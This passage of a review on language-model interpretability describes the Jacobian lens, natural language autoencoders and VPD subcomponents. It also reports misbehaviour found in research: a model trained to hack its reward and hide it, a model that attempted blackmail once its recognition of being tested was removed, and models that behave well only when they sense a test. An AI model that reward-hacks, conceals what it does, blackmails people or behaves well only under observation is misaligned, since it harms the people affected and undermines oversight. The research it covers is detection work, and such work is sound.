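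The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents without the remainder Δ. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random strength between g and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
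| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Lowering the loss from 2.94 to 2.71 takes most of the training computation, because a model improves slowly late in training. The subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant also aren't always safe to alter. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.8 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, and 25 when it had 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such attacks wouldn't be desirable, but this is a large rise.

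They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, which they present as a proof of concept. The model is about half the size of GPT-2 small and less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B, so how the method would work on a model in everyday use is still unknown.

### Words the model is ready to produce

The methods above look for mechanisms. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask instead which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one matrix for each layer ℓ:

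J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The derivative measures how a small change in the residual vector at position t would change the final layer's vector at that position or a later one. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's unembedding and look at the top words.

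On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time over 50 two-step questions.

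Each token in the vocabulary has a direction of this kind. The J-space component of an activation is the part that can be rebuilt from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In any layer of Sonnet 4.5, this component accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

That percentage is a poor measure of how much the component matters. For 90 two-step questions, the team built a vector for the unstated middle step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. The J-space held about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 percent of trials, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

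The researchers also deleted the ten most active of these directions at each token, over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, classify sentiment and find an answer in a passage. It did much worse at translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, falling well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. When the deletion covered the widest range of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

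This fits the idea that the J-space holds information for whatever later step might need it, while routine processing happens elsewhere. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the team swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for an author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. A test of the character count used to place line breaks, which Haiku 3.5 represents as a curve, gave a similar result. Numbers appeared in the lens when Sonnet had to report the count, but not when it only had to break lines in the right place.

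The lens therefore leaves out much of what earlier sections describe. It only works for concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Even in the middle layers, some lists of words make no sense. A readable list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how the model relates the three concepts.

The comparison with a "global workspace" comes from a theory of conscious access in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the evidence in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They suspect that the count of 25 active words overstates how much the J-space holds, since several words can describe one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of those words were in the J-space at a time. They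 also wanted evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. The researchers later added a test in which they blended the embeddings of two country names. Early layers followed the proportions of the blend, while layers from about a third of the way through the model mostly settled on one country. In the same collection of comments, Neel Nanda replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

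### Translation into sentences

A list of single words can't express "the user's first language is probably Russian". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to pass an activation through ordinary text. The first copy turns the activation h into a description z, and the second has to rebuild the activation from z alone. Training minimises

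‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The best descriptions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

If the second copy can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must carry information about it, but it needn't be true. In one case the model was reading about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such a false detail can survive because it still points the second copy towards Korean history. Deleting false but related claims from descriptions made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting unrelated ones did, though deleting true claims reduced accuracy the most. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative by other measures.

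The first copy's fluency also comes partly from its early training. Before the main training, it learned from summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be attending to in a text, and the team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. The first copy is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Readers can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but they have no such check for a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

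Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens more than isolated ones. They also check the descriptions by other means. For the carrot couplet, the description at the newline suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end on "rabbit". They rewrote the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. This steered the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The result extends the evidence of rhyme planning beyond Haiku 3.5, though some of the new lines were garbled.

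In another case, Opus 4.6 correctly gave 491 as the answer to a sum, although the researchers had rigged its calculator to return 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Descriptions have also helped researchers find causes that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply. This clue led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

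They then gave the tool to AI agents investigating a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide that it was doing so. With the descriptions, agents could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoder features didn't reliably help.

The method takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. It also doesn't reveal algorithms. When a model works out which month is six months after August, a description might mention 14, but it wouldn't show the circles on which Llama adds 6 and 8.

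### Full explanation or useful partial tools

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned to a more pragmatic aim than full explanation. Nanda described the change in a late 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His team now wants to ground its work in tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that stand in for important safety problems. He was influenced partly by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

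The Jacobian lens has since helped with the same problem. In a test that gives Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to blackmail someone, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space. After Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. This shows that the model's good behaviour in the test depended partly on recognising it as a test, which can be learned without a full account of the model.

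Anthropic's researchers want to use their tools for the same kind of practical work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan for future pre-release audits to check whether a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to flag transcripts for review, but they don't claim that watching the J-space is enough, because harmful behaviour that training has made routine might bypass it.

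Earlier disappointments help explain this interest in practical tools. According to Astral Codex Ten, learned features generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies, and researchers gave up hope of finding one technique that would do everything.

Cammarata, by contrast, argues that a network's own mechanisms are its readable building blocks. If he is right, researchers don't have to invent a new set of parts before they can start explaining a model. *I Can See Everything* quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks the finding could help turn alignment into a "normal science", but it also quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were much less excited than their colleagues in other fields.

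*The Beauty of Something Grown* says that if this work succeeds, developers could turn down the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, and watch for them while the model is in use. It also warns that Cammarata may have misinterpreted a correct finding, and quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's worry that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

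The pragmatists and the optimists are partly answering different questions, since a team can choose work that helps with today's models and still think full explanation is possible in the long run. But Cammarata's evidence is mostly about what individual neurons do. A full explanation also has to cover how all the parts work together, and better labels solve only some of that problem. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, even if sparse training scales well. They think people may need AI systems to make sense of these circuits, and that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
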